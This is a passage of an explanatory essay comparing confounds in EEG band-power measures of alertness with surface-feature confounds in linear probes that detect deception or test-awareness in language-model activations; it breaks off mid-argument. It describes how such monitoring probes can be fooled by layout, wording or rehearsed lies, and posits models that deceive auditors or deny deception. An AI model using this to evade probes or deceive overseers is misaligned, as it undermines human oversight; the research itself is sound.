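# Surface-feature confounds in probes that read latent states from model activations

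## What band power and linear probes measure

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a condition of a language model, such as an intention to deceive or a belief that it is being tested, from the numbers the model computes as it processes text. A probe can score well on its test data without detecting that condition if the label correlates with some other property of the text, such as its layout or vocabulary. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, has a similar weakness as a measure of alertness or attention, because light, closed eyes and other conditions also change the signal.

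Researchers use both band power and linear probes to infer a *latent state*, a condition of a person or a model that nobody can observe directly. Sleepiness is a latent state of a person, and an intention to deceive is one of a model. Researchers infer the person's state from a voltage and the model's from a list of numbers.

### EEG and band power

An EEG amplifier measures the voltage between each scalp electrode and a reference electrode. According to the review *Concurrent fNIRS and EEG for Brain Function Investigation*, the signal comes from tens of thousands of nerve cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. These cells lie parallel to one another and are active in step, so their small voltages add up. In the lighting experiment *Preliminary evidence that both blue and red light can induce alertness* (2009), researchers placed four electrodes along the midline of the head and used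 the average of two earlobe electrodes as the reference. This setup gives one voltage signal over time for each scalp electrode.

A Fourier transform rewrites each line as a sum of regular waves of different frequencies, measured in hertz (cycles per second). The power spectrum, S(f), gives the strength of the signal at each frequency f, in microvolts squared per hertz. Researchers divide it into bands called delta (roughly 0.5 to 4 hertz), theta (4 to 8), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 30). The band edges are conventions and vary between papers. Alpha runs from 8 to 14 hertz in the review of recording methods, and from 7 to 11 hertz in *AttentivU*, which describes an EEG feedback system for learners.

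*Band power* is the area under the spectrum between the two edges of a band, f₁ and f₂:

P = ∫ S(f) df, from f₁ to f₂

*Compute the average bandpower of an EEG signal* (2018), a tutorial, analyzes 30 seconds of deep sleep, sampled 100 times a second. It cuts the recording into four-second windows, computes a spectrum for each and averages the spectra. Averaging reduces random variation, but the short windows make the spectrum coarser, with steps of 0.25 Hz. The band power between 0.5 and 4 Hz, which is the area under the spectrum in that range, is 321 microvolts squared. Another method of estimating the spectrum gives 312 for the same recording, and according to the documentation for MathWorks' *bandpower* function, the result can vary with the size of the window. Two band powers are therefore comparable only if the same procedure produced both.

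In the tutorial's example, the delta band holds 78.7% of the signal's total power. Many studies report this percentage, called relative power, instead of absolute power. Because the shares of all the bands add up to 100%, alpha's share falls when beta power grows, even if the alpha rhythm has not changed.

Band power also includes activity that isn't rhythmic. An EEG spectrum has peaks, where the brain produces a regular oscillation, and beneath them a broad background that slopes downwards as frequency rises. *Relationships Between Spontaneous Alpha Oscillation and Brain Response* warns that alpha estimates can mislead if they aren't corrected for this background, and *Electrophysiological Frequency Band Ratio Measures Conflate Periodic and Aperiodic Neural Activity* extends the problem to ratios between bands. In *Revisiting Post-stimulus Theta Activity*, showing people a stimulus changed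 the background, which produced an apparent rise in theta power that did not reflect a theta rhythm. The fall in alpha after the stimulus remained after correction for the background. Band power therefore measures only how much of the voltage's fluctuation lies in a range of frequencies, and treating it as the strength of a rhythm is an interpretation.

### How alpha, theta and beta became markers

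The interpretation is as old as EEG. Hans Berger, a German psychiatrist, discovered the alpha rhythm in 1924 and published the finding in 1929. *The alpha rhythm* (Jensen and Bonnefond, 2026) recounts that he saw waves of about 10 Hz that typically shrank when a person looked at something or paid attention. Work in the 1930s confirmed this, and for more than 60 years researchers took strong alpha as the sign of a brain at rest.

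Sleep researchers have put band power to practical use. Åkerstedt (2024), in *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)*, describes his group's recordings from train drivers, whose alpha and theta power rose considerably during night runs. On several occasions when alpha power was especially high, a driver nodded off, and in one kind of incident the driver passed a red signal without stopping. Five of 25 shift workers in a process industry fell asleep during the night shift, each after a few minutes of raised alpha power. In the laboratory, people who missed targets in a simple visual task at 4 a.m. also showed strongly increased alpha power and, to a lesser degree, increased theta power.

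Beta power entered as the opposite pole. The 2009 lighting study treated low alpha and high beta as signs of alertness, alongside short response times and people's own reports. For attention to a task, Pope and colleagues used an "engagement index", which *AttentivU* adopts:

E = beta / (alpha + theta)

The index assumes that beta power is associated with mental activity and that alpha and theta power are associated with low vigilance. A change in any of the three bands can raise E, and E alone does not show which band changed.

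Mental workload has been studied for longer, with less consistent results. In *A Systematic Review of Physiological Measures of Mental Workload*, 75% of the studies that examined theta power found a statistically significant effect, against 59% for alpha and 58% for beta. Where effects appeared, alpha tended to fall as tasks grew harder, while theta and beta rose. The explanation of alpha has also changed. Researchers found in the 2000s that alpha can increase with mental effort, and Jensen and Bonnefond now interpret it as a sign that the brain is inhibiting regions the task does not need.

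### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token, often several thousand numbers long. These vectors are the model's *activations*. A *linear probe* takes one such vector, h, and turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

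Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w·h is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its weight, b is a constant, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. For an activation vector of only three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), with w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.5, the weighted sum is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. Adding b gives 1, and the sigmoid of 1 is about 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe assigns this example to the positive class. Like band power, the probe reduces many measurements to one number, which depends only on the position of h along the direction set by w.

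The weights come from labelled examples. Suppose a researcher wants a probe for deception. She writes 1,000 prompts in which a model answers an auditor's questions about a company's accounts. In half of them, she instructs the model to conceal a loss, and in the other half, to report it. She runs the prompts, checks that the answers follow the instructions, and labels them "deceptive" or "honest". For each answer, she stores the activations at one layer, for example at the last token. A fitting procedure then adjusts w and b, leaving the model unchanged, until the scores match the labels on 800 of the examples as closely as possible. It penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. She tests the probe on the remaining 200 examples.

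A researcher can summarise a probe's test results in two ways. Accuracy is the share of examples that fall on the correct side of the threshold. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose three deceptive answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies four of the six correctly, an accuracy of 67%. The deceptive answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a deceptive and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes, but a probe with a high AUROC can still misclassify many examples at a badly chosen threshold.

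The method began with image models. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to the features at each layer of a network. Each classifier computes softmax(Wh + b), which gives one score per class and reduces to the sigmoid above when there are only two classes. In ResNet-50, a network for recognising objects in photographs, the probes' error on validation images fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. A linear classifier could therefore separate the images far more easily using features from the later layers.

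Alain and Bengio also probed the successive layers of an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and the test error fell from 8% to 2% even though the layers had random weights. A successful probe therefore shows that a linear classifier can recover the label from the activations, but not that the model has learned the distinction or uses it. They also cautioned that a probe with too many features for its data can memorise the labels, which makes its results on that data meaningless.

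### Why people want such readings

Åkerstedt's group developed the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate their own sleepiness from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). *Methods for Assessment of Sleep and Circadian Rhythms in Cardiovascular Research* summarises a study of 16 women in which these ratings correlated moderately (0.56) with a set of measures that included reaction times and alpha and theta power.

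Self-ratings have known limits. *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance Using Self-Reported Alertness, Circadian Phase* (Bermudez, Klerman and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier work in which people on short sleep rated their alertness as stable after a few days while their performance kept declining for weeks. The paper's own data came from 17 volunteers who lived for weeks in a laboratory without clocks. Self-rated alertness was the best single predictor of their performance, but a weak one by itself.

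This does not make EEG a better instrument than drivers' own ratings, which Åkerstedt concluded were by far the most sensitive indicator of failing performance in driving studies. He sees a great, still unmet need for a valid objective measure. Physiological measures are attractive because they record continuously without interrupting the task (Nilsson, Bärgman and colleagues, 2022, *Let Complexity Bring Clarity*) and do not rely on drivers to be candid about whether they are fit to drive.

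A researcher who asks a language model whether it deceived an auditor can't rely on the answer, because a deceptive model could deny it. The model's earlier answers to the auditor may not reveal deception either. A wrong figure in the accounts can come from an arithmetic mistake or an attempt to mislead, and the text is the same in both cases. Activations offer evidence that doesn't depend on whether the model's statements are true. But the model computes its activations from the text it is processing, so a probe can pick up surface features of that text instead of deception.

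### What else can change the reading

A *surface feature* is a property of a text, such as its layout, length, vocabulary, style or dataset of origin, that a reader or a program can recognise without knowing anything about the state in question. In the auditing example, the word "conceal" in the prompt is a surface feature. A close counterpart in EEG is the outward circumstances of a recording, such as whether the room is dark, which an onlooker can note without judging how sleepy the person is.

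A *nuisance variable* is anything that affects a measurement other than what the researcher wants to measure. In Åkerstedt's study of train drivers, the locomotive's electromagnetic field swamped the EEG until his group filtered it out. Answer length is a likely nuisance variable for the deception probe, because activations at the last token can differ between short and long answers regardless of whether the answers are honest.

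A nuisance variable becomes a *confound* when it varies with the state or the label, so that its effect can be mistaken for the effect of the state. If every driver, alert or drowsy, sits in the same running locomotive, the engine's field adds noise to the recordings but does not help distinguish the two groups. If the researcher instead records the drowsy drivers on the train and the alert ones in a quiet office, the field alone could separate them. Similarly, answer length is a confound when deceptive answers are longer on average than honest ones, but does little harm when the averages are equal. The word "conceal" is a confound because it appears in every deceptive example and in no honest one. A probe that detected only traces of that instruction could reach an AUROC of 1.0 on the 200 test examples, since they came from the same set of prompts.

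Cleaner recordings do not remove the problem, because every physiological measure that Nilsson and colleagues know of correlates with more than one mental response. Theta power rises both when people do demanding mental work and when they are sleepy, so a rise in theta alone cannot distinguish a busy driver from a drowsy one. If theta power differs between two groups of drivers, or a probe's score differs between two groups of answers, the groups differ in something, but it could be the state the researcher labelled or something else that came with it.

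## How light, eye state and other conditions alter EEG band power

Lighting researchers measure alpha power under different room lighting to find out whether light makes people more alert. They have good reason to think it can. Besides rods and cones, the retina contains cells that respond most strongly to blue light. Through these cells' signals to the brain, light shifts the body clock and at night suppresses melatonin, a hormone that probably promotes sleepiness. If alpha power falls as people become more alert, a fall under bright light looks like objective evidence that the light increased alertness.

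But light also changes the input to the visual cortex, at the back of the head, where alpha is strongest. Webster and Ro (2020), in *Visual Modulation of Resting State α Oscillations*, recorded people looking at a visual stimulus, sitting in darkness with open eyes, and sitting in darkness with closed eyes. Alpha power was higher when there was less to see. Switching off a lamp may therefore raise someone's alpha power without making them sleepier. The difference in alpha power between a lit and a dark room combines light's direct effect on the visual system with its effect through alertness, and measuring alpha power alone doesn't separate the two.

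### Three lighting experiments

In *Temporal dynamics of EEG activity during short- and long-wavelength light exposures*, Okamoto, Rea and Figueiro (2014) seated nine adults in front of a light box at about 7 a.m. on winter mornings. After 12 minutes of darkness, the volunteers looked into the box for 48 minutes. It gave off blue light on one morning, red light on another and no light on a third. Both colours reached the eye at 40 lux, much dimmer than ordinary office lighting. In the dark condition, the only light was a faint green point that the volunteers stared at.

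Alpha power at two electrodes towards the back of the head was lower under both colours of light than in darkness, but only after about 30 minutes. Theta power did not differ between the conditions. Okamoto and colleagues concluded that both lights had improved "one measure of alertness". Because red light of this strength does not suppress melatonin at night, they also inferred that light can affect alertness without suppressing melatonin. They report no sleepiness ratings or reaction times, so lower alpha power is the only evidence that anyone was more alert.

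The half-hour delay counts against a purely visual explanation, because the visual cortex responds to a lamp almost at once. It better fits a slower process, such as people growing drowsy in the dark while the light keeps them awake. Alpha power in the dark condition was also higher the earlier a volunteer had got up relative to her usual time (a correlation of 0.59), which hints at drowsiness too. There was no such correlation under the lights. With nine people, however, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as large as 0.59 about 9% of the time (p ≈ 0.09). The paper reports a p-value below 0.01, which would require roughly 18 independent data points.

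The theta results complicate the drowsiness account. Theta power rose over the hour, which the researchers took as a sign that the volunteers were getting sleepier, but light did not slow the rise. They suggest that light may have little effect on theta in people who have just had a night's sleep.

Askaripoor, Motamedzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Image Forming Effects of Light on Brainwaves, Autonomic Nervous Activity, Fatigue*, tested 22 men in a simulated office on four days, a week apart, with a morning and an afternoon session each day. On one day the room stayed dim, at under 5 lux. On each of the other three, fluorescent tubes lit the desk at 500 lux with white light of a different colour temperature, either warm (2564 kelvin), intermediate (3730 kelvin) or bluish (7343 kelvin). During each session the men pressed a key whenever the digit 4 appeared among other digits, rated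 their sleepiness, and sat still with their eyes open for three-minute EEG recordings.

The researchers divided each man's measurements by his value from a dim period at the start of the session. Alpha power averaged 36% above that baseline in the dim condition, 22% at 3730 K, 9% at 2564 K and 6% at 7343 K. Sleepiness ratings followed the same order, at 52%, 27%, 16% and 11% above baseline. Reaction times did too, ranging from 9.5% slower than baseline in dim light to 2.4% faster at 7343 K.

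Of the lighting experiments described here, this one makes the strongest case for alpha as a marker of alertness, because three different measurements agree. However, most of that agreement comes from comparing a lit room with a dim one, where the direct effect of light on the visual system would also lower alpha. Alpha power also distinguished the warm and bluish lights from the intermediate one. Ratings and reaction times did not do so reliably across the two sessions, although their averages differed in the same direction. Alpha may be a more sensitive measure of alertness, or it may respond to some property of the light unrelated to alertness.

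That property isn't brightness, because all three lights reached the eye at about 333 lux. It also isn't the blue content that the retina's non-visual cells respond to, which was lowest in the warm light. The men in Askaripoor and colleagues' study inevitably saw the light's colour, so expectations may have affected their ratings too.

The comparison between morning and afternoon does not involve the lamps. The men were slower and more tired in the afternoon, and both differences were clearly significant. Alpha power was also higher in the afternoon. The paper describes this difference as significant, but the reported p-value is 0.07, which misses the study's threshold of 0.05. In this comparison, alpha power was a less sensitive measure than speed or tiredness.

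In *Temporal Dynamics of Subjective and Objective Alertness During Exposure to Bright Light*, Luo, Ru and colleagues (2021) had twenty adults spend five hours of an afternoon in front of a light box, once at 200 lux and once at 1,200 lux. Both levels are bright enough to see well. The participants rated their sleepiness every half hour. Every hour they took a test in which they pressed a key as soon as they heard a beep, then had a three-minute EEG.

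The brighter light did not significantly change the ratings or overall reaction speed, but it lowered relative delta power and raised beta power. It also raised relative alpha power at one electrode over the visual cortex, whereas in the other two experiments alpha changed in the opposite direction. Alpha's share of the total may have grown partly because delta's shrank. Luo and colleagues conclude that bright light raised physiological arousal without affecting how people felt or performed. The data also fit a simpler account, in which the light changed the EEG but not alertness.

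The ratings and reaction tests were sensitive enough to detect changes over the afternoon. The volunteers felt sleepier after five hours than after one and a half, and their reactions slowed between the first and the fifth hour. With 20 people, the tests could still have missed an effect of light on alertness that was much smaller than these changes.

| Study | People | Light compared | Alpha power | Sleepiness ratings | Reaction time |
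|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okamoto and colleagues | 9 | 40 lux, blue or red, against darkness | 8–13 Hz: lower in light, after about 30 minutes | none reported | none reported |
| Askaripoor and colleagues | 22 | 500 lux on the desk at three colour temperatures, against under 5 lux | 8–13 Hz: lower in all three lights | lower in all three lights | shorter in all three lights |
| Luo and colleagues | 20 | 1,200 lux against 200 lux | 7.5–12 Hz: relative power higher at one occipital electrode in the brighter light | no significant difference | no significant difference |

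Alpha power and performance can even conflict as measures of alertness. Askaripoor and colleagues cite an experiment by Min and colleagues in which light of 700 lux at the eye reduced alpha power, the supposed sign of greater alertness, but slowed reactions. They attributed the slower reactions to glare. In their survey of daytime studies, Luo and colleagues counted only four in which ratings, performance and physiology all agreed. Three found that bright light helped on every measure, and one found no effect on any.

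### Open and closed eyes

Closing the eyes raises alpha power more reliably than light lowers it. *Does Closing the Eyes Enhance Auditory Attention?* (Wöstmann, Schmitt and Obleser, 2019) tested whether the extra alpha helps people listen. In a darkened chamber, 22 people attended to one of two alternating streams of spoken numbers, with their eyes open or closed. When their eyes were closed, their alpha power was higher and rose and fell more strongly with attention, but they did not identify the numbers any better. Using the alpha signal to measure how well they were attending would have suggested an improvement that their answers did not show.

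Thielking and colleagues at Barnard College found that eye state reverses how alpha power relates to attention and sleepiness. Setting a higher threshold for closed eyes than for open eyes would correct for a constant shift in alpha power, but not for this reversal. According to Neuroscience News' *Eye State Reverses Alpha Brain Wave Link to Mind Wandering*, they recorded adults who were either paying attention to sounds or letting their minds wander, and who also reported how sleepy they felt. With open eyes, alpha power rose before people's minds wandered and when they felt sleepy. With closed eyes, high alpha power went with being alert and focused on the task.

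The team proposes that one curve, shaped like an upside-down U, explains both results. Alpha power is low when the eyes are open, which puts a person on the left side of the curve, where more alpha goes with more mind wandering. Closing the eyes moves the person to the right side, where mind wandering falls as alpha rises. If they are right, alpha power can't be used to infer mind wandering without knowing which side of the curve the person is on.

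In a hypothetical example, a woman's alpha power with open eyes is 4 microvolts squared when she concentrates and 6 when her mind wanders. With closed eyes, it is 20 when she concentrates and 16 when her mind wanders. An alarm for mind wandering that goes off above 5 works while her eyes are open, but it goes off constantly once she closes them. If the designer raises the threshold to 18 for closed eyes, the alarm goes off only when she is concentrating.

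Eye state is also a confound when it varies with state of mind. *Mind wandering on command* reports that some participants shut their eyes or turned away from the screen when told to let their minds wander, which they could do because the task was to listen. Suppose the woman in the example keeps her eyes open 90% of the time when she concentrates but only half the time when her mind wanders. Her average alpha power is then 5.6 when she concentrates and 11 when her mind wanders, mostly because her eyes are closed more often. An analyst who didn't record whether her eyes were open would conclude that mind wandering greatly increases her alpha power, although it lowers her alpha power when her eyes are closed.

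Thielking's result may explain why earlier studies of mind wandering conflict. Polychroni (2022), in *Introspection confidence predicts EEG decoding*, found that people listening to recordings had more alpha power when their minds wandered. Breath-counting experiments have consistently found less, according to the introduction to *Global alpha power fluctuations in a self-caught mind-wandering paradigm* by Rout, Duda and colleagues. If breath counters generally had their eyes closed and listeners had theirs open, eye state would account for the difference.

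The task could also account for it. Someone counting breaths is already attending to her own body, so her attention may not turn further inwards when her mind wanders. *Spontaneous thought orientation tracked by fMRI networks and EEG alpha power dynamics* links higher alpha over the visual cortex to inward attention and lower alpha to outward attention. On this view, alpha follows the direction of attention, and whether inward attention counts as mind wandering depends on the task. In *The Impact of Eye Closure on Anticipatory α Activity*, ElShafei, Orlemann and Haegens (2022) recorded the brain's magnetic fields, which carry the same rhythms as the EEG, in 33 people waiting for a touch on the skin. Alpha power over visual areas also rose as they prepared to attend to touch.

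Neither explanation fits all the results. In *Individualized pattern recognition for detecting mind wandering from EEG during live lectures*, researchers recorded EEG from 15 people at lectures on orthopaedic surgery, where attention to the task is directed outwards and most of the audience presumably had their eyes open. Both explanations predict more alpha power during mind wandering here, but the group as a whole showed less alpha power over the back of the head, and less beta power. Rout and colleagues conclude that the alpha changes in their experiment were independent of arousal, which is a further difficulty for any explanation based on sleepiness.

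Resting EEG correlates with different measures when the eyes are open and when they are closed. In *Can the Spontaneous Electroencephalography Theta/Beta Power Ratio and Alpha Oscillation*, people with more resting alpha power with open eyes were less slowed by distracting information in a reaction test. With closed eyes, resting alpha correlated instead with the size of a brain response during the test. The p-values were between 0.026 and 0.044, so these correlations are weak evidence on their own, but they don't support treating the two recordings as interchangeable.

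### Gaze, stimuli and timing

Where people look can change their alpha power even when their eyes are open. When someone attends to one side of space, alpha falls over the opposite half of the brain, and researchers often use this imbalance to infer where attention is directed. *Misinterpreting Electrophysiology in Human Cognitive Neuroscience* describes an experiment in which 28 people who could read both English, which runs left to right, and Farsi, which runs right to left, silently read single words in the centre of a screen. Their gaze drifted in the direction of the script, and alpha power fell over the half of the brain opposite the drift.

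Nobody had asked the readers to attend to either side, and the words occupied only a small area. Without an eye-tracking record, an analyst might have interpreted the EEG as showing a shift of attention between the languages. Some researchers would call that interpretation partly right, because gaze and attention normally move together. If so, the alpha imbalance adds little to what an eye tracker could have shown, and it can't establish that attention moved while the eyes kept still.

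Task design also affects band power. In an n-back task, people see a series of items and decide whether each one matches the item a set number of steps earlier. Researchers use it to load working memory, the capacity to keep information in mind for a few seconds, and commonly treat changes in theta and alpha power as measures of that load. Seitz (2026), in *Dissociating stimulus and task effects on neural oscillations during n-back tasks*, compared nine versions of the task in 36 people. The versions differed in whether the items were words, pictures or colours, how fast they appeared, which ones required a response, and whether participants received feedback.

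Theta power over the front of the head was higher for pictures than for words or colours, but only in the fastest version, which required a response to every item. Alpha power depended mainly on the structure of the task. It normally drops while people work on an item, and it dropped least in the version with the longest pauses and immediate feedback. Beta power did not change systematically in the regions examined.

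A researcher who compared a picture task with a word task could thus find a difference in theta and attribute it to memory load. Two laboratories that used the same pictures but different pauses could get different alpha results for reasons unrelated to their participants. Seitz interprets the theta effect as the extra work of taking in a picture and the alpha effect as a response to the demands of timing. On that interpretation, both bands reflect real mental processes, though not necessarily the ones the experimenter meant to study.

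According to *Distinguishing vigilance decrement and low task demands from mind‐wandering*, alpha power tends to increase when people relax, when they tire in a driving simulator and when their vigilance declines, and it also responds to mind wandering and task demands. A long, easy and monotonous task produces all of these conditions at once. If alpha rises in the last half hour of a simulated drive, the driver may be sleepy, bored or thinking about something else.

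Theta power rises in both drowsiness and focused attention, so some researchers have looked for other features of theta that might distinguish the two. *Assessing the effects of an 8-week mindfulness training program on neural oscillations* compares theta during meditation when people were focused, drowsy or distracted. When they were focused, theta was further towards the front of the head and had a higher peak frequency. The difference in location was small (effect sizes of 0.24 and 0.28 standard deviations), and the difference in frequency was moderate to large (0.51 and 0.74). Neither feature separated drowsiness from distraction. The analysis was exploratory, so the differences need confirming in new recordings, but they suggest that the EEG contains information about a person's state that theta power alone does not capture.

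### Muscle activity

Scalp electrodes also pick up electrical activity from the muscles of the forehead, jaw and neck. This activity covers a wide range of frequencies and overlaps with the beta band. Frowning or clenching the teeth can therefore raise beta power, and with it the engagement index, whether or not the person is paying attention.

This problem can be dangerous when it affects the bispectral index, which anaesthetists use to judge whether a patient is unconscious. A monitor calculates the index from forehead electrodes by combining several features of the EEG, including the power at fast frequencies. On its scale of 0 to 100, awake people usually score above 90, and the target during surgery is between 40 and 60.

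Schuller and colleagues (2015), in *Response of bispectral index to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers*, gave ten people drugs that paralyse the muscles but do not cause unconsciousness. The volunteers stayed fully awake, and a cuff kept the drug out of one forearm so they could signal with that hand. After the paralysis set in, the bispectral index fell on both monitors, to lows of 44 and 47. In some volunteers it stayed below 60 for several minutes, and it did not return to its starting level until they could move again.

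The volunteers' consciousness had not changed, but their muscle activity had dropped. Schuller and colleagues concluded that the monitor displays a waking value only when there is muscle activity as well as a waking EEG. The two occur together in most awake people, so tests on people who were awake or asleep without the drugs would not reveal this dependence. It matters in surgery because patients often receive the same paralysing drugs, and a patient who is paralysed but conscious has no other way to show it.

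Removing unwanted signals before the analysis helps, but it can also affect the result. Okamoto and colleagues discarded every one-second segment in which the voltage swung by more than 30 microvolts or the eye electrode registered a large movement, and kept 61% of the data. Strong alpha waves can exceed 30 microvolts without any muscle activity, so this limit may also discard some of the activity under study. Methods that subtract an estimate of the muscle or eye signal, as confound regression does in brain imaging, also remove brain activity when the estimate contains it.

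### Reading the time of the recording

Time can be a confound, as a dispute over EEG image classifiers shows. In *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification*, Spampinato and colleagues (2017) showed six people photographs from 40 categories, such as dogs and pianos, for half a second each. A neural network identified the category from the EEG with about 83% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

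The photographs had appeared in blocks, with all 50 pictures of one category in a row, and the researchers had split each block between the training and test data. An EEG drifts over a session as electrodes settle, skin conductance changes and people tire, so recordings made a few seconds apart resemble each other more than recordings made ten minutes apart. A classifier could therefore get the category right by matching a test recording to training recordings from the same block, without using any information about the picture.

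Li and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*. They recorded new data with the same kind of pictures, once in blocks and once with the categories randomly mixed. Classifiers again scored far above chance on the block recordings, but only about chance on the mixed ones. The researchers then relabelled the mixed recordings as though the pictures had come in blocks. Accuracy rose well above chance again, even though the new labels had nothing to do with what people had seen, because each label again corresponded to its own stretch of time.

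Palazzo and colleagues, who include members of the original group, accepted part of the criticism in a reply. After they filtered out slow drifts, accuracy on their own data was about 50%, much lower than before but still 20 times chance. They also tried to identify the blocks using EEG recorded between them, when the screen was blank, and accuracy was at or near chance. They argue that if time alone had produced the original result, the blank periods should have been identifiable too. But seeing 50 dog pictures in a row may also put a viewer into a frame of mind that lasts as long as the block. The surest test is still the mixed session, where a classifier has to rely on the response to each picture, and both groups report accuracy near chance there.

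### Band power in one person and a fixed setting

Band power can still be useful. Researchers who rely on it can reasonably reply that many of its failures come from comparing different people, rooms or tasks. If the same person sits in the same light with her eyes open and does the same task, most nuisance variables stay constant, and a change in alpha power is more likely to reflect a change in her state. Åkerstedt's recordings from train drivers on night runs come close to these conditions.

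Evidence also suggests that people differ enough to need separate analysis. *Individualized pattern recognition for detecting mind wandering from EEG during live lectures* analysed each of its 15 participants separately and found patterns that the group averages had not revealed. A detector fitted to one person could use that person's pattern, even if it ran in the opposite direction to someone else's. The gain in accuracy from EEG can still be modest. In *Spontaneous thought orientation tracked by fMRI networks and EEG alpha power dynamics*, EEG distinguished inward from outward attention 62.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance if the two states were equally common.

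EEG band power can differ between days even when the person and the setting stay the same. Luo and colleagues measured the same 20 people on two days, under the same 100-lux light, before the experimental lighting began. The participants' sleepiness ratings and reaction speeds did not differ significantly between the days, but power in several bands did. The researchers therefore divided each later value by that day's baseline, which corrects for differences between days but not for drift within a day. A driver's alpha power may change over an eight-hour shift because she is tired or because her electrodes are drying out.

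## When a surface feature is a confound and when it is not

A drying electrode changes a driver's alpha power but not her sleepiness. Bright light in the cab may change both. The odometer reading changes neither, although it rises along with her sleepiness over the shift. A condition E can therefore be related to a state S and a measurement M in three ways:

- E changes M directly, like the drying electrode.
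- E changes S, and S changes M, as when light wakes the driver and her alpha power falls.
- E merely occurs together with S in the data, like the odometer reading.

Light may do the first two at once. Two equations keep the effects apart:

M = aS + bE + noise

S = cE + U

Let E be 1 when a lamp is on and 0 when it is off. The coefficient a is the change in the measurement for each one-point increase in the state, b is the lamp's direct effect on the measurement, and c is the lamp's effect on the state. U stands for everything else that affects the state, such as last night's sleep. Substituting the second equation into the first gives M = (ac + b)E + aU + noise.

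If a researcher randomly assigns people to sit under the lamp, U is the same on average in both groups, and the groups' average measurements differ by ac + b. Without random assignment, the people under the lamp may be d points sleepier for some other reason, and the difference becomes ac + b + ad. Random assignment removes the ad term, but it does not separate the lamp's direct effect, b, from its effect through the state, ac.

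Suppose each point of sleepiness raises alpha power by 2 units. A lamp makes people 1 point less sleepy and also directly lowers alpha power by 3 units. Switching it on changes alpha power by 2 × (−1) − 3 = −5 units, but only −2 of those units come from the change in sleepiness. The table compares this lamp with two others.

| Lamp | Effect on sleepiness (c) | Alpha change through sleepiness (ac) | Direct alpha change (b) | Observed change | Change in sleepiness if alpha reflected nothing else |
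|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both effects | −1 | −2 | −3 | −5 | −2.5 |
| Direct effect only | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 | −1.5 |
| Effect through sleepiness only | −2.5 | −5 | 0 | −5 | −2.5 |

The lamp with only a direct effect leaves people as sleepy as before, but a researcher who relied on alpha would conclude that they were 1.5 points less sleepy. The other two lamps produce the same drop of 5 units, so the researcher could never tell them apart by repeating the comparison between light and dark.

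To split the sum, the researcher needs a second measure of sleepiness, and sleepiness must vary while the light stays the same. Suppose a woman in the dim room rates her sleepiness 4 after a full night's sleep and 6 after a short one, and her alpha power rises from 12 units to 16. The light did not change, so the 4-unit rise in alpha goes with the 2-point rise in sleepiness, and a is 4 ÷ 2 = 2. If her rating then falls by 1 point when the lamp goes on and her alpha power falls by 5 units, sleepiness accounts for −2 units and the direct effect of the light for −3.

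This calculation is only as accurate as the ratings, and it assumes that a is the same in both lights. Eye closure seems to violate that assumption, because it reverses the relationship between alpha and mind wandering and so changes the sign of a.

A condition is a confound for a reading of S if it varies with S in the data and also affects M by a route that bypasses S. A lamp that lowered alpha only by waking people up would not be a confound, because the alpha reading would be correct. For a linear probe, M is the score, S might be an intention to deceive, and E might be the word "conceal" in the prompt. Physiology sets a and b for alpha power, but for a probe they depend on the weights chosen in fitting, so two probes for the same state can have different confounds.

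### Exam layouts, dangerous words and lies on stage

A model may infer from lettered answer options that it is being tested. The layout then causes the belief, so a probe for that belief should give multiple-choice questions a higher score. Removing every trace of the layout from the activations could also remove some of the belief's effect on them.

A multiple-choice layout is a confound only to the extent that it raises the probe's score without changing the model's belief that it is being tested. A booking chat might list the available tables by letter, which gives the model no reason to think it is being tested. A casual message might contain a well-known exam question, which the model could recognise without lettered options. A probe that detected only layout would wrongly give the booking chat a high score and the casual message a low one.

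When the surface feature is a dangerous word, the latent state can cause it, because someone who plans to make sarin is more likely to mention sarin. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests come from people who intend harm. The word appears in 8 of those and in 40 of the other 990, which come from students, novelists and worried readers of the news. Seeing the word raises the chance of harmful intent from 1% to 8 in 48, or about 17%.

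The word is therefore evidence, and a filter could sensibly use it to select requests for review. But a probe that detected only the word would flag 40 harmless requests, miss 2 harmful ones and do no better than a text search. If the researcher claims that the model has recognised the user's intent, the word is a confound, because it can affect the activations even if the model has drawn no conclusion about the user.

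An actor who says "I never saw the letter" on stage says something false, and his character is deceiving another character, but the actor isn't deceiving anyone. In an ordinary lie, the falsehood, the portrayal of someone deceiving and the intention to mislead the listener occur together. A probe trained and tested on ordinary lies could respond to any of them and get the same score.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran two existing deception probes on texts that separate deceptive wording from an intent to deceive. In some, a model repeated a deceptive line like an actor rehearsing. The researchers labelled every text honest, but the probes often classified them as deceptive. Whether that is an error depends on the state the probe is supposed to detect. A probe for any portrayal of deception would be right about the rehearsed line, but a probe meant to warn developers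 that a model is misleading its user would be wrong. Choosing the right label is also hard because, as Gupta and colleagues note, intention is difficult to define formally.

### From a test score to a claim about a state

*Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey, describes the usual inference: if a probe performs well, researchers say that the model has learned information relevant to the property. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a stronger assumption, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. Applied to a latent state, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

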